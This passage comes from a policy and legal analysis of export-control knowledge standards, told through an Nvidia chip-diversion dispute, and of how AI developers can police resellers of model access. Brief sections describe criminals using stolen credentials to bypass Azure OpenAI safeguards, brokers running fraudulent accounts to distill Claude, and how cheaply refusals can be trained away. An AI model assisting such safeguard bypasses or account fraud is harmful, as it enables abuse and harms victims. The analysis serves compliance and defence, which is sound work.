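The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department published a joint timeline on November 17. The table below combines it with Singapore's findings, press reports and the testimony of Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Information on the later imports comes from Bloomberg's reporting, which Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*.

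| Date | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce begins investigating Megaspeed after noticing suspicious activity | Commerce |
| Late 2024 | Commerce checks chips already shipped to Megaspeed | Commerce and Nvidia |
| February 2025 | Singapore begins investigating suspected false declarations about servers | Singapore police and customs |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Commerce and Nvidia |
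| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect Megaspeed and interview its chief executive | Both governments and Megaspeed |
| June 2025 (disputed) | Nvidia blocks sales to Megaspeed | Nvidia |
| Spring or summer 2025 | Teter learns that Huang and other executives have discussed Singapore's investigation with Megaspeed | Senior Nvidia executives |
| October 2025 | A US senator writes to the commerce secretary about press reports on Megaspeed | The public |
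| October 2025 | Megaspeed refuses Nvidia full access to a Malaysian site, and Teter orders a block | Nvidia and Megaspeed |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia | Megaspeed; Bloomberg reported it a year later |
| November 2026 | The US government says the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed | The public |
| December 1–3, 2026 | Huang testifies to the House and Senate, and Teter to the House | Congress, then the public |

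No court has found that Megaspeed diverted any of its chips, and Singapore's police did not find enough evidence that its then chief executive had committed an offence. Evertiq reports that the police did conclude she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role, and that Singapore warned her and barred her from returning. Megaspeed says it takes export controls "extremely seriously" and has hired a US law firm to count all its chips.

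### Did Nvidia stop selling in June or October?

An Nvidia spokesperson said the company blocked all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, and the US government's timeline gives the same month. But Teter testified that he was sure only of the October block, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). He also testified that Nvidia had not given the government the June date, and suggested that officials might have read it in the press.

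A third statement is hard to reconcile with either date. In mid-November 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed and had been told no. A company that had already stopped selling would normally have mentioned that first, though Nvidia may have asked before imposing the block.

The date of the block affects Nvidia's liability. If the block began in June, Nvidia acted within weeks of the request for records, which suggests that it took the warning seriously. But Megaspeed was importing new chips five months later, and how it got them would need explaining. If the block began in October, the November imports are less surprising, because those chips may already have been on their way. But Nvidia would have kept Megaspeed as a permitted customer for about five months after investigators asked about it by name.

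The imports were worth about $787 million, or roughly $45,000 per chip. Megaspeed could have bought the chips from a server maker that already had them, so the imports don't prove that Nvidia broke its own block. They also don't prove diversion, because Malaysian trade records show only that the chips arrived in Malaysia.

Part of the explanation may be that Nvidia did not tell the server makers that distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. Teter indicated this was possible, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's majority wrote that summary, and the committee's chairman is a critic of Nvidia. If the summary is accurate, Megaspeed had an obvious way around the block, because it had bought most of its early hardware through another company.

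### What Huang's denial covers

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony of December 3, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He added that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

If true, this answers an accusation that Nvidia knew in the ordinary sense, but not one based on the high-probability test in the export rules. Suppose a sales director thinks there is a 70% chance that a customer is a smuggler. She is waiting for an inspection, so she can honestly say she doesn't believe it yet. The rules still treat her as knowing if 70% counts as a high probability. To answer an accusation under that test, Nvidia would have to deny that anyone whose knowledge counts as the company's was aware of a high probability of diversion.

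The definition of knowledge in the bribery statute, the FCPA, would help Huang more, because it protects someone who actually believes that the suspected fact is false. Not believing that Megaspeed was diverting chips is not quite the same as believing that it was honest. Huang came closer to claiming that he believed it was honest when he told House members on December 1 that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Under a rule worded like the FCPA, a jury that believed him would have to find that he lacked knowledge. The export rules contain no such exception, though a sincere belief in Megaspeed's honesty would still be evidence that he was not aware of a high probability that it was diverting chips.

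A "reason to know" test, in the usual sense, depends on what a careful company would have concluded from the same facts, so the denial is no defense under it. The export rules use the phrase but define it in the same way as knowledge, so BIS could not rely on carelessness alone, although someone suing for negligence could.

The word "customer" is also ambiguous. Nvidia's accounts distinguish direct customers from indirect ones, and Megaspeed was often an indirect customer. Teter accepted that Nvidia must not ship to a server maker if it knows that the server maker will supply a cloud company that is diverting chips. Nvidia would have to know both that the server maker will supply the cloud company and that the cloud company is diverting chips. If it is unsure of each, the probability that both are true is lower than the probability of either one.

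Suppose Nvidia thought there was a 70% chance that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and a 60% chance that a server maker's next order was for Megaspeed. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. If the server maker then confirms that the order is for Megaspeed, the chance rises to 70%. The answer to one question could therefore change the sale from probably lawful to probably unlawful, which gives a chip maker a reason not to ask. BIS's warning against self-blinding applies here, and a chip maker that didn't ask for that reason would have a weak defense.

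### The warning signs, and who could see them

Some of the signs were public, and others were visible only to Nvidia or another seller. Most also had a possible innocent explanation.

| Sign | Who could see it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New company, split from a Chinese firm with state-backed investors | Anyone who researched its ownership | The separation was genuine |
| $2 billion of purchases soon after its founding | Its suppliers, and Nvidia if it tracked indirect sales | Demand for AI computing was growing very fast |
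| Purchases through a sanctioned company's US subsidiary | The subsidiary, and Nvidia as the source of the chips | The subsidiary's own sales were lawful |
| Commerce's checks and request for records | Nvidia | Investigators also examine honest companies |
| Restricted access to the Malaysian site | Nvidia | Malaysian officials were inspecting it |

The first two signs are weak on their own. Megaspeed was founded in 2023, so it could not have received advanced chips before October 2022. That matched one of the flags that BIS published in May 2025, but every other new AI cloud company matched it too. Megaspeed's ownership deserved a closer look because of the license requirement for buyers with Chinese parent companies.

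The request for records in May 2025 was much stronger evidence because it named Megaspeed. From then on, Nvidia could not claim to know only that some customers diverted chips. Nvidia did not have to conclude that Megaspeed was guilty, but a careful seller would at least have paused new orders until it had inspected the servers. If Nvidia blocked sales in June, it did roughly that.

In a public letter dated October 13, Senator Tom Cotton told the commerce secretary that Megaspeed was "yet another case of diversion" (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). He was relying on a press investigation and stated as fact what investigators had not established. His letter was a reason to ask questions about Megaspeed, but it did not prove that diversion had occurred.

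Later that year, Nvidia's own inspections produced conflicting evidence. In mid-November, Nvidia said its checks had found everything in place. In December, it said it had checked more warehouses containing the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they held none of Megaspeed's equipment. Nvidia would not comment when Bloomberg asked about the discrepancy.

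Teter testified that Nvidia's team had not physically verified every chip and could not rule out small-scale diversion, or diversion after its visits. No seller can rule out diversion completely, so this admission does not establish a high probability of it. The committee also says Teter indicated that, in 2025, he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips are less than 0.3% of the number Megaspeed imported that November, so a counting error is a plausible explanation. But at the average price of those imports, they would be worth about $2.2 million, enough to justify a second count.

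Megaspeed's refusal of access was the most serious warning sign. Teter recalled Megaspeed saying that Nvidia's staff could not open crates because the Malaysian government was inspecting the site. Nvidia could have tried to confirm this with Malaysian officials. Teter instead ordered the block on sales, which is what BIS advises when a seller cannot resolve its concerns. If Nvidia had not blocked sales before then, it would find it harder to explain why it had not done so after a request from federal investigators.

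### Does the lack of a government warning matter?

Nvidia emphasizes that it blocked Megaspeed voluntarily, since the company was not on the Entity List and was not the subject of an "is informed" letter. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, points out that Huang's defense is easier to make if the government suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never formally told Nvidia to stop. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has asked why the administration did not share its concerns. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wants a list of every "is informed" letter that BIS has issued since January 2025.

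A formal letter would have simplified the legal position. Without one, Nvidia's liability for most sales depends on knowledge, and a seller can be aware of a high probability that a customer is smuggling even if the government has never mentioned that customer.

The government's silence is still relevant evidence, because Commerce had investigators and access to intelligence that Nvidia lacked. If Commerce did not think the evidence justified restricting Megaspeed, Nvidia can argue that an ordinary company had no reason to think worse of Megaspeed. Nvidia also says that Commerce has allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components since the block, which officials would be unlikely to do if they had already decided that Megaspeed was a smuggler.

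But governments have reasons to keep quiet about suspects, who might hide evidence if they learned of a warning. Teter testified that when he asked BIS enforcement officials about the investigation, they said it would be "highly unusual" to discuss an ongoing one. He could infer little about Megaspeed's guilt from their refusal, but it confirmed that there was an investigation.

Nvidia's strongest argument on this point is that it asked the government whether to cut off Megaspeed and the government said no. But Bloomberg found that Nvidia's count of the chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If officials relied on that count, they may have greatly underestimated the problem. Nobody has shown that Nvidia knew the count was wrong, and an innocent mistake would not amount to smuggling. But it would still weaken Nvidia's claim to have relied on the government's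 advice, and BIS would probably give the company less credit for cooperation.

Accounts also differ on why Commerce stopped its own inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to The New York Times. EconoTimes reported that Commerce paused the inquiry at the Justice Department's request, which fits the official statement that the Justice Department took the lead. A company's lawyer may properly ask officials about a customer, and the order of events alone does not show that the lawyer's call ended the inquiry.

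### A possible conflict of interest

Huang had an undisclosed personal relationship with the Megaspeed executive whom Singapore was investigating. He also attended a meeting about that investigation with her, a Megaspeed lawyer and other Nvidia executives. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to find out what was happening. When House members asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to approach the US government as a favor to the Megaspeed executive, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

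Huang testified that nobody at Nvidia knew of the relationship, so it could not have affected whether staff told him about the block. Even if he is right, secrecy would have made the conflict harder to manage, because Nvidia could not keep him out of decisions about Megaspeed without knowing about the relationship. Legally, a conflict of interest matters mainly as a possible motive for avoiding bad news. It is not evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips or that Huang thought it did. Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation, and Huang resigned on November 12. The company reinstated him 11 days later, according to ABC News' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026).

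### The charge of willful blindness

On December 4, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, released the transcript of Huang's interview. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), they accused him of "a willful blindness to his role in our national security." That criticizes his general attitude, but the legal doctrine of willful blindness is narrower. They would have to show that he thought it highly probable that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he deliberately avoided finding out.

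Most of the evidence in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) concerns what Huang did not know or recall, including how many chips Megaspeed had bought, what due diligence Nvidia had done and why it stopped selling to Megaspeed. These gaps are surprising for a chief executive preparing to testify about a customer worth billions of dollars. Huang has moved away from his 2025 claim that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He now accepts that there have been reports of smuggling, and Meeks says Huang agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

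In Huang's favor, his failure to remember a fact in December 2026 does not show that he avoided learning it in 2025. Chief executives of large companies normally leave customer checks to specialists, and Huang said he relied on Teter for export compliance. Delegation becomes willful blindness only if the executive suspects the truth and arranges not to learn it. Nvidia's staff also asked to see inside Megaspeed's Malaysian site, and Nvidia stopped selling when they could not. A company trying to stay ignorant would have had little reason to do either.

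Huang said he learned of the block "quite a bit later", but Teter testified that he told Huang "right away" and that Huang accepted it. If Teter is right, Huang would have known that his general counsel distrusted Megaspeed enough to stop supplying it, though not necessarily that it had diverted anything. If Huang is right, it is fair to ask why the news took so long to reach him. He said Megaspeed had become a small customer by then.

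After releasing Teter's transcript, the chairmen made a more specific accusation, questioning "whether NVIDIA maintained basic export control compliance systems". This is closer to BIS's guidance, which warns that a company may be self-blinding if it has no procedure for bringing awkward facts to senior staff. The facts about Megaspeed did reach the general counsel, who had the power to act on them. If Nvidia didn't tell its server makers about his decision, that may have been the bigger weakness.

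The public evidence against Huang is weaker than the evidence against Frederic Bourke, the investor in the Azerbaijan scheme, whose recorded phone call and choice of companies suggested that he was avoiding the truth. Nobody has published a comparable recording or message from Nvidia. Emails sent between May and October 2025 could strengthen the case against Huang or support Nvidia's account, although the House committee says Huang testified that he routinely deletes messages. Scott said at the Senate hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

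## What model developers owe over those who resell access

When Nvidia wanted to check Megaspeed's servers, it had to send staff to Malaysia, and Megaspeed limited what they could see. A developer that runs its own model can monitor use more easily because every request reaches its computers. But if a request comes through a reseller, the developer may be able to identify only the reseller, not the customer who made the request.

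US law has no general rule on how closely a developer must check the people behind a reseller, and EU law deals mainly with how developers test and document their models. Most of the rules on resale come from contracts the developers wrote.

### What the developer can see and stop

| Route | What the developer can usually see | What it can stop | What it can only forbid by contract |
|---|---|---|---|
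| Cloud marketplace | Total usage, and whatever the cloud company shares | A customer, if the cloud company agrees to act | Misuse or resale by the cloud's customers |
| Company building on the model | The company's account and its requests | A request, or the whole account | Careless checks on the product's users |
| Authorized reseller | The reseller's identity and its customers' combined requests | The reseller, or one customer if it can tell them apart | Sales to excluded customers |
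| Unauthorized broker | Accounts that look ordinary, and patterns that link them | Each account it finds | Opening new accounts and reselling them |
| Open weights | Perhaps the number of downloads | Nothing after release | All misuse |

In a cloud marketplace, the cloud company holds the customer's details and may run the model on machines that the developer cannot access. Amazon, for example, has told customers of its Bedrock service that it does not share their prompts with the companies whose models it sells. The developer then depends on the cloud company to notice misuse.

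A company that builds a product on the model sends its users' requests through its own account. The developer can read a request but may not know who wrote it. To address this, the company can attach a code to each request that identifies the user without revealing their name. The developer can then block one abusive user without blocking the others. OpenAI supports such codes, which address the same problem that Cox faced with shared internet addresses.

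An authorized reseller is in a similar position, except that its customers can use the model for almost anything, while a dictation tool is used mostly for dictation. The developer has more bargaining power with an authorized reseller than on the other routes, because it can refuse to authorize one that won't pass on user codes.

A broker hides the resale, so the developer has to discover it before acting. The contract may also not bind the broker's customers. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are meant to bind anyone who uses the service, but a court might not enforce them against a customer who never saw them.

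### Monitoring and customers' privacy

Businesses often want the developer to promise not to keep or read their prompts, which may contain medical records or trade secrets. Stored prompts can leak, and a court can order the developer to hand them over. Resellers also worry that a developer could learn who their customers are and sell to them directly.

But the developer can learn a lot without reading prompts. In an example with invented numbers, a reseller has 10,000 users, 20 of whom are fraudsters. The developer could scan everyone's prompts with an automated filter and have staff read the flagged conversations. The filter flags 90% of the fraudsters and, by mistake, 1% of the honest users. Or the developer could first use payment details, connection data and request timing to pick out a group containing 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest users, then run the filter only on that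 group.

| | Users whose prompts the filter scans | Honest users whose conversations staff read | Fraudsters caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter scans everyone | 10,000 | 100 | 18 |
| Other signals first | 515 | 5 | 14 |

The second method spares almost all the honest users but misses about four more fraudsters. That is probably a good trade for ordinary fraud. For misuse that could kill many people, a developer would have a strong case for scanning everything. The figures are correct only if the filter has the same error rates in the smaller group, which may not be true.

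A developer that promises to keep no records can still filter out obviously harmful requests as they arrive. But it cannot compare requests over weeks or across accounts, which is the only way to detect some misuse.

Developers may also have a legal reason to avoid looking for misuse. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability, but warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks. Arlen and Kraakman identified the same problem for companies that monitor their employees. A developer that cites a privacy promise as its reason for not looking is therefore more credible if it still collects the less intrusive signals. If it gives those up too, it is harder to tell whether it is protecting privacy or avoiding knowledge of misuse.

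### Identity checks, resale terms and ownership bans

In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organizations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API. Each ID could verify only one organization every 90 days, which made it harder for a broker to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes it says people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts. An ID check establishes who opened an account but not who uses it afterwards, and a broker can pay other people to lend their names.

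Contracts cover part of that gap. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to resell access without its approval, and developers commonly require businesses that build on their models to make users follow the developer's usage policy. These clauses pass the duty down the chain and give the developer a clear right to close the account. But a reseller can agree to them without checking anybody, just as a smuggler can promise not to re-export a server, so the clauses alone don't prevent misuse.

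Some bans depend on who owns the customer. Anthropic said in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that firms from places it does not serve, including China, were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. Since September 2025 it has refused to serve any company whose ownership subjects it to control from such a place, wherever it operates. That includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered there.

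The ban resembles the US rule on chip buyers with Chinese parent companies, but it is Anthropic's own policy, which export law did not require. BIS has since removed its unenforced control on model weights. If a Chinese firm owns 60% of a software company in Singapore, that company cannot buy access to Claude, even if it makes accounting tools for local restaurants. If the firm owned 40%, Anthropic would have to decide whether the firm controlled the company in some other way, such as by appointing the board. A passport scan from the person opening the account would not show who owns or controls the company, so the developer or its reseller has to look up the company's owners.

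### Stolen accounts and Storm-2139

Some resellers sell access that belongs to somebody else. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members of the network found customers' login credentials exposed in public sources and used them to enter accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. It alleges that they then bypassed the safeguards and resold access with instructions for making prohibited content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

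Microsoft describes a group organized much like a supply chain, in which "creators" wrote the tools, "providers" adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and users made the images. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. Microsoft says the seizure and the court filings led some members to blame each other, including in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the case to criminal authorities.

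Identity checks would not have prevented this, because the accounts belonged to genuine customers. A sudden change in an account's location, volume or type of request would have been a better warning. The case also shows how important the cloud company is on this route. OpenAI developed the models behind the Azure service, but Microsoft had the customer accounts and filed the lawsuit.

### Copying a model through resold accounts

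Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through resold access. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies commonly and legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude. Anthropic does not sell access in China, and it says the three companies used commercial proxy services, which resell access on a large scale.

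By Anthropic's count, the companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so a limit on each account's usage would have caught few of the accounts. One broker ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, some through other companies' clouds, and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. If one account had been closed, the broker would have lost less than 0.005% of the network and opened another.

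Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and thousands of similar prompts targeted the same narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Other companies had seen the same actors on their own systems, which helped Anthropic identify who was responsible.

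This account comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject because the companies it accuses are its competitors. That interest also gave it an unusually strong reason to investigate, since a developer loses business when a rival copies its model. Developers have less reason to look for someone using a model to defraud a pensioner, because the pensioner bears the loss. Evidence that developers can detect copying through brokers therefore does not show that they look as hard for crimes against other people.

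Brokers also supply criminals. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency did not say how many attackers used each. It named the two as alternatives, so some attackers who lost their broker would presumably switch to an open model. Shutting down brokers would still hinder them if the open models were weaker or harder to set up.

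### The EU AI Act along the supply chain

The EU AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider must document the model and explain its capabilities and limits to businesses that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

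These duties stay with the developer when another business puts the model into a product, although that business is responsible for the finished system. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the duties do not stay with a developer that has explicitly excluded the EU market. The Act does not specifically require a developer to identify its resellers' customers, but a developer that must reduce the risk of its model helping with a large cyberattack could hardly ignore a reseller that sells to anyone. The EU's code of practice for these models mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard.

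A business that modifies a model rarely becomes a provider itself. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it does so only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. This threshold exempts small companies that adapt a model to their own field, but also most companies that weaken its safeguards. Williams and colleagues report that further training typically uses less than 1% of the computing power of the original training, and that removing a model's refusals takes fairly little.

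Other rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications. A reseller that puts its own name on such a system, or repurposes an ordinary one so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. Most of these rules are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone systems until December 2, 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law also gave the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

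### Compensation under the revised Product Liability Directive

The AI Act provides for fines but not compensation for victims. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation for harm caused by products marketed after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and imposes strict liability, so a victim only has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

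A company's X-ray tool might use another developer's voice recognition model. If the model transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen" and a patient gets the wrong dose, the patient can sue the toolmaker. The patient can also sue the voice developer if a defect in its model made the tool defective. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as the maker of the modified version. An ordinary reseller is liable mainly when the victim cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the reseller fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Resellers therefore have good reason to keep records of where they bought access.

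The directive will help few victims of deliberate misuse. It covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial loss, so a pensioner who sends money to a scammer has no claim under it. A physically injured victim would still have to prove that the model was defective, and a product is not defective merely because a criminal can misuse it.

### State laws and the US proposal on cloud customers

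California's frontier-model law, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois enacted an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026 (KPMG, *Regulatory Recap*, 2026).

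The California and New York laws cover companies that train the largest models, not businesses that only resell access. They don't require developers to know who their resellers' customers are. But California can penalize a large developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published plan. If the plan says the developer vets everyone who gets access to a dangerous capability, supplying an unvetted reseller could violate it. The developer's voluntary promise is then legally binding, much like a condition in a chip license.

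The federal government came closer to a direct rule on resellers in January 2024, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the requirement would also cover the companies' foreign resellers, and that the government could restrict access by hackers it identified. The proposal also addressed foreign customers who train large AI models on rented computers.

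The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. This is a serious problem when sales go through intermediaries. A cloud company that sells through a reseller in Brazil may never have seen the end user's name, and the reseller may hold it in a file that Brazilian privacy law protects. The rule would have had to require the reseller to do the check and give the cloud company a way to verify it.

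The Commerce Department does not appear to have finalized the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. The chip rule of November 2026 partly serves the same aim by restricting chips for data centers that serve large Chinese customers, but it requires no general identity check for cloud users. Even the 2024 proposal might have missed many brokers of the kind Anthropic described, because it concerned rented computing infrastructure, while those brokers resell access to a finished model.

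### How indemnity clauses move the cost

A developer's contract may include an indemnity, which requires the reseller to cover the developer's losses if a third party sues the developer over what the reseller's customers did. Williams and colleagues note that developers also disclaim liability for changes that other companies make to their models.

Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $3 million to a hospital after one of a reseller's customers used the model in an attack. The developer must pay the hospital regardless of what its contract with the reseller says, because the hospital never signed that contract. The developer can then demand $3 million from the reseller. If the reseller has $200,000 in assets and $1 million of insurance that covers the claim, the developer recovers at most $1.2 million and bears at least $1.8 million itself.

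An indemnity is worth only as much as the company that gives it, so one from an anonymous broker is worth nothing. Courts may also refuse to let a company pass on a criminal fine, and the EU directive bars companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

The indemnity clause gives the reseller a reason to check its customers, whom it knows best, but it also weakens the developer's reason to prevent misuse. A small company that builds a medical tool on the model may accept the clause because it has no power to negotiate, even though it cannot inspect the model or repair its safeguards. A fairer clause would make each company pay for what it controls. The reseller would cover losses from customers it failed to check, and the developer would cover failures of its own safeguards and any misuse that continued after someone reported it. Requiring the reseller to carry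 insurance would make it more likely that the reseller could pay, and would give an insurer a reason to scrutinize it.

### A reseller program for a model developer

A company that sells through foreign agents usually sorts them by risk, checks the riskier ones more closely, keeps the right to inspect their books and drops those that break the rules. A model developer could adapt each of these steps for its resellers.

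| Risk | Example | Before the first sale | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Accounting firm using the model for its own staff | Match the company's registration with its payment details | Automated signals |
| Medium | Software company with 500 business customers | Check its owners, try the product, read its rules for users | User codes, and a yearly review of its abuse rate |
| High | Reseller of general access to customers it does not name | Verify its owners and a sample of customers, with approval from outside the sales team | Volume limits, independent audits and test purchases |

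The tier should also depend on the model. A reseller of an old model that summarizes documents needs less scrutiny than one offering a new model that is good at finding security flaws. The developer could give untested resellers only the weaker model for their first six months.

Resellers' prices are as informative as distributor discounts are in bribery cases. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a given amount of use and sells it to authorized resellers for $8. Someone advertising the same access for $4 would lose $4 on each sale if they had paid the reseller price. They may be running a short promotion, but they may also be using stolen credentials or free credits meant for startups and universities, or passing off a cheaper model as the one advertised. A developer can search for such offers without reading any prompts.

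An audit of a model reseller should compare the customers on file with the usage, whereas a bribery audit looks at invoices and payments. Suppose a reseller declares 40 small law firms as its customers, with 2,000 staff in total, but its account sends 90 million requests a month, or 45,000 per person. Automated agents can generate heavy traffic, so this isn't proof of undeclared resale, but the reseller should be able to show which firms run them. If the reseller wants to keep its customer list secret, an independent auditor can check the list and report only whether it matches the usage.

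Test purchases are cheaper and harder for a reseller to fake. The developer pays someone to apply to the reseller as a customer it should refuse, such as a company with no address and an owner in an excluded country. If the reseller accepts three of five such customers, its written policy matters very little.

Usage signals matter more in this program than in an anti-bribery program because the developer gets them continuously. The developer should ask about shared payment methods, synchronized requests and use from places where the reseller has no declared customers, and record the answers as a chip seller would. It should also share technical indicators with the cloud providers that sell its model, since a broker banned from one will try another.

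The contract should let the developer act in stages. The developer could block a single user immediately, limit the reseller's volume while it investigates, and terminate the contract if the reseller conceals customers or ignores repeated warnings. A reseller might get 30 days to fix missing paperwork, but it should get no such period for active fraud. Its honest customers also need a way to move their accounts, or the developer will hesitate to cut off a large reseller whose customers include hospitals. Before terminating a reseller, the developer should look for linked accounts so it can close them all at once.

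Some of the cost of a program like this falls on small resellers, who may struggle to pay for audits. The developer can limit this cost by charging nothing for low-risk checks and accepting an audit done for a competing developer.

### Where the program stops working for open weights

Almost none of these measures work once a developer has published a model's weights, because the developer no longer has accounts to close or resellers to audit. A license can forbid fraud, but the developer will rarely learn who broke it. Someone can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards and publish the result under another name. Williams and colleagues cite a count of more than 900,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, many of which seem to be modified versions of others.

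The developer's best opportunity to act is before it publishes the weights. It can test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. It can also offer the model through its own API for a few months and watch how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish. Whether the developer should be liable for a bad decision is a separate question.

Companies that run open models for paying customers still have some control over how those customers use them. A host can see its customers' accounts and requests, as the developer would if it ran the model itself, and can cut customers off. A developer could write a license that requires large commercial hosts to check their customers, and could enforce it against a known company with assets. But a customer the host rejects can download the same model and run it on a rented server.

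## Whether these standards change what companies do

Liability rules for sellers may lead companies to adopt checks without changing whom they supply. If companies do refuse suspicious buyers, those buyers may go to a competitor. Judging the rules therefore requires evidence on whether companies adopt compliance programs, whether the programs change their decisions, and whether the misconduct they target becomes rarer. The last is the hardest to establish because people hide bribes and smuggled servers.

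### Researchers posing as customers

Some of the best evidence on whether standards change companies' decisions comes from firms that sell shell companies, which have no real business but can hold bank accounts and property. Criminals use shell companies to hide bribes. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, says authorities must be able to find out who really owns a company. In practice, that depends on whether the firm that sets up the company asks the customer for identification. Like a chip reseller, this firm may lose the sale if it asks.

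Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these providers in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company, and asked what documents they would need. To comply fully, a provider had to demand a certified copy of a photo ID, such as a passport. In 48% of replies, the provider asked for less than this, including 22% in which it asked for no identification at all.

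The researchers also varied the emails at random to test what affected providers' replies. The baseline customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. The "corruption" customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. Other emails mentioned penalties for breaking the rules or offered extra money for confidentiality. In a separate test on American providers, one version said that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforced disclosure.

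| Email | No ID required | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| International: baseline | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| International: corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| International: penalties mentioned | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| International: extra payment offered | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
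| US: baseline | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| US: IRS mentioned | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 79.9% |

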